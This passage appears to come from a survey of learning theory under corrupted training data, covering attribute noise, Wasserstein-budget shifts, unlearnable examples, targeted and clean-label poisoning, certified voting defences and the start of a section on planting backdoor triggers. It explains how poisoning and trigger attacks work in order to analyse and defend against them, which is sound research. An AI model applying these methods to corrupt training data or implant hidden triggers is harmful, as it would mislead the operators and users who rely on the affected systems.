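*Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* (Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, 2001) gives a more precise criterion for uniformly random inputs. It allows any distribution D over patterns of attribute flips, and its lower bounds hold even if the learner knows D. The analysis uses the fact that a uniformly random input is still uniformly random after some of its attributes flip. Seeing a noisy input with the original input's label is therefore equivalent to seeing a clean input x with the label of a noisy copy of x.

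So at each input x, the learner can at best discover the average label of the noisy copies of x. Two rules are hard to tell apart if these averages are almost the same everywhere. With labels written as +1 and −1, the noisy distance between rules f and g is

Δ(f, g) = ½ · average over x of | average over a of [f(x ⊕ a) − g(x ⊕ a)] |,

where a is a random pattern of flips from D and x ⊕ a is x with those attributes flipped. The noisy distance of a class is the smallest value for any two of its rules that disagree on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Bshouty and colleagues proved that a learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to 1/Δ. If Δ shrinks faster than any power of n, the class isn't learnable from a reasonable amount of data.

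Parity rules show how quickly that can happen. A parity rule picks a set of k attributes and answers according to whether an odd or even number of them are present. One flip within the set reverses the answer, and two flips restore it. If each attribute flips independently with probability p, the average label of the noisy copies is the correct label multiplied by (1 − 2p)^k. Two different parity rules disagree on half of all inputs, so for two that use k attributes each,

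Δ = ½ (1 − 2p)^k.

At a flip rate of 10 per cent, this is 0.26 for three attributes. For 50 attributes, it is about 7 in a million, so the bound on the number of examples is on the order of 140,000. For 200 attributes, the bound is about 5 × 10^19 examples.

Bshouty and colleagues proved that the class of all parity rules cannot be learned under any noise process, even a known one, unless some single pattern of flips has a noticeable probability. Independent flips at a rate of 1/n are an exception because the pattern with no flips occurs in about 37 per cent of examples. At a constant rate, every pattern becomes extremely unlikely as n grows.

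"Unlearnable" has a weaker meaning here than in the gap example. If flips are independent and occur at a known rate below one half, Δ is never zero, so enough data would identify the right parity rule. The error floor is therefore zero, but the required sample size becomes enormous. If the noise is unknown, the floor is above zero again, because "attribute 1 is present" with no noise produces the same data as "attribute 1 is absent" with noise that flips everything.

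Rules that are less sensitive to single flips are easier to learn. Any rule on yes-or-no attributes is a weighted sum of parity rules, and one standard learning method estimates these weights from data. The noise multiplies the weight of a parity over k attributes by (1 − 2p)^k, and a learner that knows p can divide this factor out if k is small. Bshouty and colleagues use this to learn shallow Boolean circuits, for which parities over few attributes have nearly all the weight. Their method takes slightly more than polynomial time and requires the flip rate to fall slowly as the number of attributes grows. They also claim a general theorem in which the running time depends polynomially on 1/Δ, but a margin note in the manuscript marks one step as flawed, because estimating a single leftover weight may take more data than the theorem allows. The circuit result doesn't seem to depend on that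 step, since none of the factors it has to divide out is too small.

If the goal is only to do somewhat better than guessing, some classes can be learned even when the noise is unknown. Jackson's *Uniform-Distribution Learnability of Noisy Linear Threshold Functions with Restricted Focus of Attention* gives simple learners that do this for linear classifiers on uniformly random inputs. They tolerate unknown attribute noise at an essentially optimal rate, but malicious noise only at a rate of order 1/√n.

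### Learning a distribution from points that have moved

In distribution learning, the examples have no labels, and the question is whether a learner can still estimate the original distribution from the moved points. *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (Boushehrian and Najafi, 2025) answers this question for sample-compressible classes of distributions. A class is sample compressible if a fixed procedure, the decoder, can approximately reconstruct any distribution in the class from a few well-chosen sample points and a few extra bits.

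A normal distribution on a line can be described by just two sample points. A reasonably large sample will contain one point close to μ − σ and another close to μ + σ, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The decoder takes their midpoint as the mean and half the distance between them as the standard deviation. Because μ and σ are unknown, the learner tries every pair of points and tests the resulting candidates on fresh data.

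If random noise has moved every point, the learner can also try every likely movement of the chosen points, on a fine grid, and subtract each one before decoding. One of these guesses will be almost right. This adds many candidates, but the number of examples needed to choose among them grows only logarithmically with their number. For noise with standard deviation σ₀ in each of d columns, and a decoder that uses τ points, the learner needs on the order of dτ log(1 + σ₀)/ε² additional examples, up to further logarithmic factors.

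Two conditions have to hold. First, the decoder must be stable, so that a tiny error in the chosen points changes its output only slightly. The class of all normal distributions violates this because σ can be arbitrarily small. To approximate a very narrow normal distribution in total variation, the learner has to locate its mean to within about σ, and for any sample size, some distributions are too narrow for the learner to do this through the noise. Boushehrian and Najafi prove that no amount of data is enough for this class. The class becomes learnable again if σ has a positive minimum value.

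Second, the distributions in the class must differ in more than very fine detail, because noise blurs such detail. Their counterexample consists of the rippled densities (1 ± sin kx)/2π on the interval from 0 to 2π. Each is at a total variation distance of about 0.32 from the uniform distribution, however large k is. But normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks the ripples to 0.61 of their original height when k = 10, and to about four millionths of it when k = 50. As k grows, the noisy versions become indistinguishable, although the originals stay equally far apart.

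The paper also covers a real adversary who sees the sample and knows the algorithm but may move only s of the n points, each by at most C in every column. The second condition is then unnecessary, since most points are still clean. The learner divides the data into 2s + 1 groups, at least s + 1 of which the adversary hasn't touched, and uses each group to choose a candidate. It then looks for s + 1 candidates that are close to one another. At least one of them comes from a clean group, so all of them are close to the truth.

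The number of examples this learner needs grows logarithmically with C but quadratically with the number of moved points, s, as ds²/ε². With a million examples in one column and ε = 0.1, the theorem covers about 100 moved points, or 0.01 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result therefore allows every point to move at random, but the adversary may move only a few points, though it may move them a long way. The result doesn't extend to an adversary who moves every point slightly, and the gap example shows that no learner can beat some such adversaries.

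### A budget for total movement

The limit δ applies to each example separately. The alteration model can also limit the total alteration, which is usually expressed as a Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are pictured as piles of sand of equal weight, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. The Wasserstein-2 distance uses the root mean square of the distances instead, so long distances count for more.

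With 1,000 examples and a Wasserstein-1 budget of 1, the adversary can either move every example by 1 or move ten examples by 100 each. With a Wasserstein-2 budget of 1, the adversary can still move every example by 1, but can move ten examples by only 10 each. Under total variation, which corresponds to a control rate, each moved example uses the same amount of the budget, however far it moves.

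The gap no longer protects the learner if the adversary's limit applies only to the average movement across examples. Let γ be 0.05 again, and suppose 1,000 clean examples include 50 at 0.55, all positive in one case and all negative in the other. The rest are negative examples at 0.45 and positive ones at 0.65. In the first case, the adversary moves 25 negative examples from 0.45 to 0.55 and 25 positive ones from 0.55 to 0.65. In the second, he moves 25 negative examples from 0.55 to 0.45 and 25 positive ones from 0.65 to 0.55. If the remaining examples are suitably divided between 0.45 and 0.65, the two altered samples are identical, with 25 examples of each label at 0.55. A learner that gives fixed labels therefore has an error of 5 per cent in one of the cases, although the average movement was only 0.005, a tenth of γ. In general, an average movement of b produces an error of b/(2γ)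 in this way. The error grows in proportion to b from zero, whereas with a limit on each example, learning fails suddenly at δ = γ.

Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, worked out exactly how much such a budget increases the error in some basic statistical problems. One of their motivations is a shift that occurs without an attacker, when hospitals image tissue samples differently. Every picture changes a little, and few stand out as outliers.

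Consider estimating the mean of a normal distribution from n examples under a Wasserstein-2 budget of ε. The ordinary average has a root-mean-square error of σ/√n on clean data. Moving the examples can shift the average by at most ε in the root-mean-square sense, so the total error is at most

σ/√n + ε.

The adversary reaches this bound by looking at the sample and moving every example in the direction of the average's chance error. Chao and Dobriban proved that no other estimator has a smaller worst-case error, for any ε. With σ = 10, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, the error is 1.1. An adversary who must choose a constant shift before seeing the sample can still cause an error of about 1.005 in the average, so seeing the sample helps only a little. More data can reduce the error to 1 but not below it.

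This reverses the usual advice to use a median when some of the data may be corrupt. Under a Wasserstein-2 budget, the adversary gains little by making a few values enormous. Moving 1 per cent of the examples by 10ε uses the whole budget but shifts the average by only 0.1ε. The best attack shifts every example by the same amount, and a median gives no protection against that. The same paper shows that, for similar reasons, ordinary least squares is the best method for prediction in linear regression.

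The mean can't benefit from small shifts going unnoticed, but some estimates can. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, reports the exact rate for estimating the height of a density at one point, which he derived with substantial help from GPT-5 Pro after the 2023 bounds had failed to match. For a density on a line with bounded slope and a Wasserstein-2 budget of ε, the smallest possible squared error is of order

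max(n^(−2/3), ε^(4/5)).

The first term is the error from having limited data, and the movement adds no error as long as the second term is smaller. At ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at about 250 examples, ignoring constants. Beyond that, more data no longer helps. The best method is still the standard one, which averages over nearby examples, but the neighbourhood has to stay wide enough to absorb the movement. The movement adds less error for smoother densities, because averaging over a wider neighbourhood blurs them less.

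Real corruption may combine both types of budget. *Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) uses a model in which the adversary first shifts all the data slightly, within a Wasserstein budget, and then replaces a fraction of it with outliers.

### Transformations at test time

None of these budgets describes the structure of the changes. An adversary who can only rotate images, for example, may change every pixel value a lot and still do little harm. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, describe changes by specifying the permitted maps, much like a transformation class. In their setting, the learner trains on clean data and must do well on new inputs transformed by any map T in a collection, with the labels unchanged.

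Their learner picks the rule h with the smallest worst-case error on the training sample, where the worst case is taken over all maps T in the collection. If the composed class, which contains every combination "apply T, then h", has VC dimension v, then a number of examples proportional to v/ε² is enough to come within ε of the lowest worst-case error that any rule in the original class can achieve.

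The composed class can be much richer than the original. For every k, Montasser and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension 1 whose composed class has VC dimension at least k, and any learner that must output a rule from the original class needs a number of examples at least proportional to that larger value. But many natural maps don't increase the VC dimension. For example, a neural network starts by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so applying a linear map T first only changes that matrix, and the combination is another network of the same kind.

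Similarly, for thresholds on a line, shifting the input by up to 0.05 and then applying a threshold is the same as applying a slightly different threshold, so the composed class still has a VC dimension of 1. Yet in the gap example, where the adversary shifted the training data by 0.05, every learner had an error of at least 25 per cent in one of the cases. So we can't tell from the VC dimension of the composed class whether a learner tolerates altered training data.

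A learner with clean training data can apply every permitted map to the sample and check how well each rule performs, whereas a learner with altered data sees only the result of one unknown map. Suppose the adversary applies a single reversible map T to every training input. The correct rule for the altered inputs is then "undo T, then apply c", where c is the correct rule for clean ones. The learner can learn this combined rule, and the VC dimension of the class of such combinations gives the number of examples it needs. But to label a clean input, it would first have to apply T, which it doesn't know. The result of Montasser and colleagues therefore covers fitting the altered data but not labeling clean inputs.

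### Images altered to make training fail

Some data owners now want to act as the adversary. People who publish photographs, for example, may not want companies to train on them, so researchers have looked for changes too faint for a viewer to notice that make images useless for training. They call the altered images unlearnable examples. In *Learnability Lock*, Peng and Chen (2022) credit the first such method to a 2021 paper by Hanxun Huang and colleagues, a different group from the one that wrote the 2011 attack taxonomy.

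The 2021 method uses "error-minimizing noise". It alternates between training a model on the altered images and adjusting the alterations to make the model's training error as small as possible. This makes the alterations predict the labels, so a model later trained on these images relies on the alterations and learns little about the pictures. It gets clean images wrong because they don't contain the alterations.

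A rough calculation shows how faint changes can be so informative. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the owner gives each class its own random pattern of plus and minus signs, and adds or subtracts 0.03 at each value accordingly. This moves each image by 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.7, in the direction of its class's pattern. If the clean values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the clean images also have a standard deviation of about 0.25 in that direction. The shift is more than six times as large, so the pattern alone identifies the class almost perfectly. Small movements closed a gap in the gap example, but here they open a new one that has nothing to do with the content of the images.

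Peng and Chen made the changes reversible. The simpler of their two versions multiplies each pixel value by a number close to 1 and adds a small amount, using different numbers for each class. The numbers act as a key, because anyone who has them can undo the changes and train normally. The images evidently still contain the information, and only ordinary training has failed, which is a much weaker result than an error floor.

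The learner also benefits from moving second. Unlike the attacker in the game between defender and attacker, an owner who publishes altered images has to move first, and whoever collects the images can then choose a training method suited to them. An error floor would hold whoever moved first, but without one the owner has to rely on the collector not finding such a method.

One obvious way to try to learn from the altered images is adversarial training, which trains a model on each image after making the small change that most increases the model's error. If that change may be as large as the owner's, it can cancel the owner's pattern, and the model has to use other features of the image. In 2022, Peng and Chen listed vulnerability to adversarial training as a major weakness of earlier methods and claimed that their own method was more resistant.

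Later methods are stronger but don't make training fail completely. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tries to raise the data's Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible classifier on a given distribution. Under adversarial training, a model still reached a test accuracy of 74.5 per cent on the altered data, which the paper gives as 21.5 per cent lower than training on the original images. A model that is right about three times out of four has clearly learned something about the images, though the paper calls it largely unusable in practice, which may be true for a commercial product. The baseline seems to be ordinary training on clean data. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat even on clean data, so the alterations probably explain only part of the drop.

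*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) also reports conditions under which existing methods fail to keep data unlearnable. Because test accuracy alone can mislead, it proposes a measure of unlearnability based on how the loss changes around the trained model. *DiffUE* (2026) lists several countermeasures that try to make altered images learnable again, including one that uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. It also describes work that offers formal guarantees of unlearnability, and extensions to music and video. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) concerns the vulnerability of unlearnable examples to pretraining, in which a model first learns from other data. A pretrained model already has features that recognize real objects, so it needs the pattern less than a model trained from scratch.

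## How much control does it take to make one chosen prediction wrong?

Many attackers care about only one prediction. A loan applicant wants the bank to approve one application, and the focused attack on SpamBayes was meant to block one message. Targeted poisoning is corruption of training data chosen to make the prediction on one particular test input wrong. The standard model works like this:

1. The adversary picks a distribution of labelled inputs.
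2. Chance draws a training sample from it and, separately, one test input with its label.
3. The adversary sees both and replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples.
4. The learner trains on the result, without knowing which input is the target, and then labels the target.

The learner's error is the probability that it mislabels the target. A nasty adversary also sees the sample before he acts, but he has to produce one corrupted data set for all future inputs. A targeted adversary can corrupt the data differently for each input, so he can use his whole budget on each one.

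Ji Gao, Amin Karbasi and Mohammad Mahmoody showed in 2021 that PAC learning is still possible under targeted poisoning if the share of the data the adversary controls goes to zero as the sample grows. Later work covers adversaries who control a constant share.

### Why the error grows with the VC dimension

Suppose η is 0.1 per cent and the concept class has a VC dimension of d = 10, so its rules can label some set of ten inputs in every possible way. Nine of these inputs each make up just under 0.2 per cent of the clean data, and the tenth makes up the rest. In a sample of a million, each of the nine appears a little under 2,000 times, and the adversary may change 1,000 examples.

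Without a target, the adversary can relabel half the copies of one rare input, which forces the learner to guess its label. This uses up his budget, so the other eight rare inputs keep their correct labels. If he has a target, he waits to see which input the learner will have to label, then relabels half the copies of that one. The learner then has to guess whichever of the nine comes up. The nine inputs make up almost 1.8 per cent of the data, and for at least one way of labelling them the guesses are wrong at least half the time, so the error is about 0.9 per cent. Under untargeted nasty noise, a learner with fixed labels can keep its error to 2η, or 0.2 per cent.

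Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that the lowest achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension, whenever some rule in the class labels the clean data perfectly. While the VC dimension mainly affects how many examples a learner needs under malicious or nasty noise, a larger one raises the lowest achievable error under targeted poisoning. If d is around 1/η, there are distributions on which no learner can guarantee a small error against this kind of attack.

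Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner can reach this order by dividing the training set into about 7ηn parts, where n is the number of examples, training a rule on each part and taking a majority vote. With a million examples and η = 0.1 per cent, there are 7,000 parts of about 143 examples. The adversary's 1,000 changes can affect at most 1,000 parts, or one seventh of the votes.

Suppose that, without an attack, fewer than a sixth of the rules would be wrong on the target. Even if every affected rule then votes wrongly, less than a third of the votes are wrong and the majority is right. The attack can therefore succeed only on inputs where at least a sixth of the rules would be wrong without it. The probability of drawing such an input is at most six times the average error of a single rule. Each rule is produced by the one-inclusion graph algorithm, and the algorithm's usual error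 bound of d/(k + 1) for k clean examples applies because the argument counts only the mistakes that the rules would make without an attack.

Smaller parts would give the adversary a smaller share of the votes, but each rule would be less accurate. With parts of this size, the error is at most 42ηd. That is 42 per cent for d = 10 and η = 0.1 per cent, far above the 0.9 per cent in the example. Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound is ηd/32, or about 0.03 per cent. They did not try to find the best constants, and they list narrowing the gap between the two bounds as an open problem.

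The learner makes no random choices, so the adversary can know exactly how it works. Randomizing would reduce the error by at most a constant factor, because the lower bound also covers randomized learners. The majority vote usually lies outside the concept class. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues also give a learner that outputs a single linear classifier, but its error is of order d³η.

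### When no rule is perfect

Real labels are often inconsistent. For example, if two people file the same newsletter differently, no rule can match both labels. The usual measure in this case is excess error, the learner's error minus the error of the best rule in the class.

The simplest example has a single input whose label is the result of a coin toss. The learner sees many past results and has to predict the next one. The adversary knows the next result and can change some of the past ones.

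Suppose the coin is fair, the learner predicts whichever result is more common in a million tosses, and the adversary can change 1,000 of them. If the next toss is heads, the adversary wants tails to be more common. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 500, so it exceeds 501,000 only about 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the adversary can make tails more common by changing heads to tails. The learner is therefore wrong about 98 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

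Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness. A sensible learner predicts tails if every toss was tails and heads if every toss was heads. As the coin's probability of heads rises from 0 to 1, the learner's probability of predicting heads changes continuously, so for some coin it is exactly one half. If the adversary chooses that coin, he can reverse the prediction from almost any sample of n tosses by changing on the order of √n of them, up to a logarithmic factor. The best guarantee for a deterministic learner is therefore an error of C · OPT plus a term of order dη, where OPT is the error of the best rule and C is a constant of at least 2.

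They left open whether randomized learners could do better. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomized learners can, and that the lowest excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

For the coin, a majority vote over about 1/η randomly chosen tosses is enough. With η = 0.1 per cent, that is 1,000 tosses, and the adversary has changed one of them on average. The number of heads in 1,000 fair tosses has a standard deviation of about 16, so one change rarely alters the majority. The learner errs about 52.5 per cent of the time, an excess error of 2.5 percentage points. A smaller sub-sample would be even harder to manipulate, but it would more often be wrong for a slightly biased coin.

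No learner can do much better than this. As the coin's chance of heads rises from ½ − √η to ½ + √η, the learner's probability of predicting heads must rise substantially, or it would make too many mistakes even without an attack. At η = 0.1 per cent, this range is about 6.3 percentage points wide. The adversary can shift the apparent chance of heads by η in either direction, which spans 0.2 points, so the range contains about 32 such spans. In at least one of them, the learner's probability of predicting heads must rise by at least about 1/32 of the total rise. The adversary picks a coin in the middle of that span, then lowers the apparent chance of heads if the next toss is heads and raises it if the next toss is tails. This adds an error of order √η.

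When d coins are equally likely to be the target, an adversary who uses his whole budget on the target coin can change a fraction dη of its tosses, which gives an excess error of order √(dη). He also has to choose the coins' biases independently at random, since otherwise the learner might infer something about the target from the other coins. For ten coins and η = 0.1 per cent, he can change 1 per cent of the target's tosses. If the learner votes over 100 random tosses of a fair target coin, the attack raises its error by about 8 percentage points.

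### A learner that is hard to sway

A majority vote over a sub-sample works for coins, but in a richer class a few changed examples can alter which rule a learner picks. For a class of m rules, Chornomaz and colleagues instead pick a rule h at random, with probability proportional to

e^(−t·L(h)), where t = √(ln m / η).

L(h) is the share of training examples that rule h gets wrong. Replacing a fraction η of the examples changes every L(h) by at most η, so each rule's probability of being chosen changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη). With 1,000 rules and η = 0.1 per cent, t is about 83 and the factor is at most 1.18. A larger t would favour accurate rules more strongly but would also give the adversary more influence. This choice of t balances the two effects and gives an excess error of order √(η ln m) if the sample is large enough. Differential privacy commonly uses the same method of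 random choice.

If the class is infinite, the learner first uses a small random part of the data to reduce the class to a finite list of representative rules. For d = 10 and η = 0.1 per cent, this part contains about 100 examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the chance that the adversary has changed any of them is only about 10 per cent.

The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. Suppose it draws a number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r is below the probability of heads it calculates from the data. For the fair coin above, the adversary can lower this probability from 50 to 47.5 per cent. That changes the prediction only if r lies between the two values, which happens 2.5 per cent of the time whether or not he knows r. A deterministic learner does worse because the adversary can choose a coin for which its prediction is easy to reverse. He can't do that here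 because he has to choose the coin before the learner draws r.

The table compares the orders of error for d = 10 and η = 0.1 per cent.

| Adversary and data | Order of error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted nasty noise, perfect rule exists, fixed labels | 2η | 0.2% |
| Targeted, perfect rule exists | dη | 1% |
| Targeted, no perfect rule | √(dη) above the best rule | 10% |

The first row is an exact lower bound, but the other two leave out constants. In the last case, Chornomaz and colleagues prove a lower bound of √(dη)/36, which is about 0.3 per cent at these values, and an upper bound that exceeds 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing. The rates are more informative about how the error changes with the control rate η. Reducing η by a factor of 100 reduces the error by the same factor if a perfect rule exists, but only by a factor of 10 if none does.

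### Misleading a learner with correct examples

An adversary who adds only correctly labelled examples can raise the average error of empirical risk minimization (ERM) slightly, but he can do much more harm if he knows the target test point. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study an adversary who sees the clean sample and the target and can then add any number of such examples. They cite 2018 experiments in which Ali Shafahi and colleagues used attacks of this kind to make neural networks misclassify a chosen image, with little change in overall accuracy.

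Blum and colleagues measure the damage by the attackable rate, the probability that a fresh input is one the adversary could make the learner misclassify. Each input may need a different set of added examples.

Two learners that make no mistakes on their training data can have very different attackable rates. Suppose each rule labels one interval of numbers between 0 and 1 positive and everything else negative, and the true interval is empty, so every example is negative. A learner that picks the shortest interval consistent with the data always picks the empty one, so no correctly labelled example can mislead it. Another learner picks the longest interval that contains no negative example. To attack a number x, the adversary adds negative examples in all the other gaps between training examples until the gap around x is the longest. The learner then labels x positive. If the inputs are spread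 continuously, this works for almost every x, so the attackable rate is 100 per cent.

Some classes have a safe learner, including the class of rules that require certain attributes to be present and others absent. One safe learner for this class predicts positive if every rule that fits the data does, and negative otherwise. It never labels a negative input positive, and adding correctly labeled examples never makes it miss more positive inputs. Every class of VC dimension 1 also has a safe learner.

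Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions have no guaranteed protection against this kind of attack unless the clean inputs keep some distance from the boundary. The proof in three dimensions places all inputs on a sphere. A flat boundary meets the sphere in a circle, and in the hard case every clean input lies on this circle and is positive. To attack a point x on the circle, the adversary draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at x, then adds as many random points from it as there are clean examples. These points are negative under the true rule.

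The learner sees positive points on one circle and negative points on the other. It could see the same data if a different linear rule were correct, the clean data came from the second circle, and the adversary added the points on the first. Every label would still be correct, but x would be negative. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so in at least one of them it is wrong about x half the time, however many clean examples it has. The same attack works for almost every point on the circle.

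The attack relies on clean inputs that lie on the boundary. If clean inputs are instead separated from the boundary by a margin, linear classifiers become learnable again. One of Blum and colleagues' learners covers the space with balls too small to contain clean inputs of both labels, and gives a new input the label of the training examples in its ball. It needs up to (2/γ)^n balls, where γ is the margin parameter and n is the number of attributes. With γ = 1/8, that is up to 256 balls for two attributes and about a trillion for ten.

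The number of examples needed must grow exponentially with the number of attributes. For γ = 1/8 and an attackable rate of 5 per cent, the lower bound is about 250 examples for 1,000 attributes and about 10^33 for 10,000. So the proof doesn't rule out practical learners for a few hundred attributes, although the ball method would already be unusable at that size.

A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from both classes, needs exponentially many training examples to withstand an adversary who adds just one. In high dimensions, a new positive input can be far from every positive training example. If the adversary adds a correctly labeled negative example that is closer to the input, the machine labels the input negative, even though its average error on clean data is close to the best possible.

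### Limiting the number of additions

Learning is possible for every class of finite VC dimension if the adversary can add at most t examples and the learner has enough data. Blum and colleagues randomly divide the data into 10t + 1 blocks, run ERM on each block to get a rule, and take a majority vote of the rules. For t = 10, at most ten of the 101 blocks contain added examples. If the vote is wrong, at least 51 rules are wrong, and at least 41 of them come from clean blocks. This is unlikely if each block has enough clean examples for ERM to find an accurate rule.

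The method needs on the order of dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an attackable rate of ε. For some classes, every learner needs at least on the order of dt/ε examples. If the adversary adds t examples to a set of m, the control rate η is about t/m, so the attackable rate is on the order of dη, the same as when the adversary can replace examples.

The method also works if the added examples have false labels. So for the hardest classes of a given VC dimension, requiring the adversary to use correct labels makes little difference once the number of examples he can add is limited. Blum and colleagues never add more examples than there are clean ones in their impossibility proofs, and they conjecture that an adversary who can add unlimited examples is not fundamentally stronger than one who can at most double the data.

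### Certificates for individual predictions

These theorems bound the error before anyone has seen the data. The operator of a trained system might instead want to know whether an attack could have changed one particular prediction. A certificate gives a number of changes to the training set, and an adversary who made no more than that many cannot have changed the prediction. The prediction can still be wrong, since the learner might have made the same error without the attack.

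*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) also gets certificates by dividing the data and voting. The method assigns each example to one of k parts, trains a classifier on each part, and outputs the label with the most votes. The assignment depends only on the example's contents, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. If it depended on the order of the data, a single insertion could shift every later example into a different part.

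Suppose there are 250 parts, and for some image 170 classifiers vote "cat", 40 vote "dog" and the rest vote for other labels. Inserting or deleting one training example affects one part, so it changes at most one vote. The worst change turns a vote for "cat" into one for "dog", which reduces the lead of 130 by two. After 65 such changes, the two labels are tied at 105 votes each. The prediction stays "cat" after any 65 insertions or deletions, or any 64 if "dog" wins ties. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may end up in a different part, so the certificate covers about 32 altered examples.

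Using more parts gives the adversary a smaller share of the votes but leaves each classifier with less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions for which the method both correctly labels and certifies at least half of the test images.

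| Data | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |

This is a little under 1 per cent of the training set on MNIST and about 0.02 per cent on CIFAR-10, where even that required a large loss of accuracy. When the MNIST training set was split into 3,000 parts, each classifier had only 20 images and was right about half the time, but the classifiers' combined vote was right 93 per cent of the time. A prediction without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, because the calculation assumes that a single example gives the adversary full control of a classifier's vote.

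Certificates can be much larger if the adversary can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn useful features from all the training images without their labels, so it needs few labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10, this version tolerated 392 changed labels and was 89 per cent accurate.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes several related methods, including bagging, which trains classifiers on random subsets that may overlap and gives guarantees that hold only with high probability. It also notes that certificates of this kind cover attacks that plant a hidden trigger, if a model trained on clean data would correctly classify the input with the trigger.

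### The lethal dose conjecture

Voting works best when each classifier can learn from very little data. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that the amount of data needed for learning limits every defence. If even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input accurately, no learner trained on N examples would tolerate more than order N/n poisoned ones. For instance, if an accurate prediction takes at least 1,000 clean examples, a learner trained on a million examples would tolerate at most on the order of 1,000 poisoned ones.

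The formal version applies to each input separately, since some are easier to learn than others. Here n is the size of the smallest sample from which some learner gives the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability τ. The conjecture is that, for every learner, an adversary can reduce the probability of that label to 1/k, where k is the number of labels, with on the order of N/n insertions and deletions in expectation. The definition of n has to exclude learners that ignore the data, since a learner that always answers "cat" would label a cat correctly without any examples.

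Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for two simple tasks at opposite extremes. In the first, the learner has to match each of k kinds of input to its own label, which takes on the order of k examples. An adversary can pick one of the k labels at random and swap it with the target's label throughout the training set. A learner that treats all labels alike then gives the correct answer for the target with probability 1/k. The swap changes at most about 2/k of the examples, so with 100 labels, the adversary needs to change only about 2 per cent of them.

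The second task has m inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorize them. It needs on the order of m examples to have a good chance of seeing the target. The target makes up about 1/m of the data, so an adversary needs a control rate of 1/m to change the labels on all its copies. Wang and colleagues also report a proof for classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction.

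The more general argument concerns two distributions that require different answers for the target. If the total variation distance between them is δ, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart, and an adversary can make them look the same by changing a fraction δ of the data. These two facts support the conjecture only if about 1/δ clean examples are also enough to tell the distributions apart.

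They may not be when labels are noisy. For example, one coin might come up heads 51 per cent of the time and another 49 per cent. The distance δ is 0.02, so 1/δ is 50, but a learner needs about 4,100 tosses to tell with 90 per cent confidence which coin it has. For a million tosses, N/n is about 240, yet a majority vote over all of them tolerates almost 10,000 changed tosses. The ratio of tolerated changes to N/n grows without limit as the coins get closer to fair. The conjecture therefore seems to need an extra condition, such as labels with little noise.

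Where it does hold, dividing the data and voting is the best possible defence up to a constant factor, as long as the underlying learner uses data efficiently. Wang and colleagues tested whether more efficient use of data helps in practice by training the classifiers on altered copies of their images, a standard way to get more out of a small data set. Choosing better alterations doubled the number of changes the defence was certified to withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, without lowering accuracy.

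The conjecture is about attacks on a single prediction. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the power of an adversary who wants to cause many errors. The changes that make one prediction wrong may not affect another, and this adversary has to fit the changes for every error into the same training set.

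## When can a hidden trigger be planted, and how few poisoned examples does it take?

A backdoor makes a learner give the adversary's chosen answer whenever an input carries a certain mark, called the trigger, while behaving normally on ordinary inputs. The adversary can decide after training which inputs to attack, whereas in targeted poisoning he corrupts the training data with one test input in mind. For instance, a spammer might get messages containing an unusual character into the legitimate mail used to train a filter. If the filter learns to treat the character as a sign of legitimate mail, he can add it to any later spam to get it through.

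Error floors cover only mistakes on clean inputs, so they don't measure the harm from a hidden trigger. If no ordinary message contains the trigger character, the filter can make no mistakes on clean mail while the attack works every time, so testing it on ordinary mail won't reveal the problem.

### Spare capacity in the concept class

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) describe the adversary's options as a class of patch functions. A patch function changes an input without changing its correct label. The adversary picks a patch function and a target label. He then draws random inputs with the opposite correct label, patches them, gives them the target label and adds them to the training set.

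The learner uses empirical risk minimization (ERM). If some rule in the concept class fits the whole training set without a mistake, the attack succeeds, and the learned rule gives the target label to almost all patched inputs, however many clean examples there are. With enough clean examples, the learned rule is also accurate on clean inputs.

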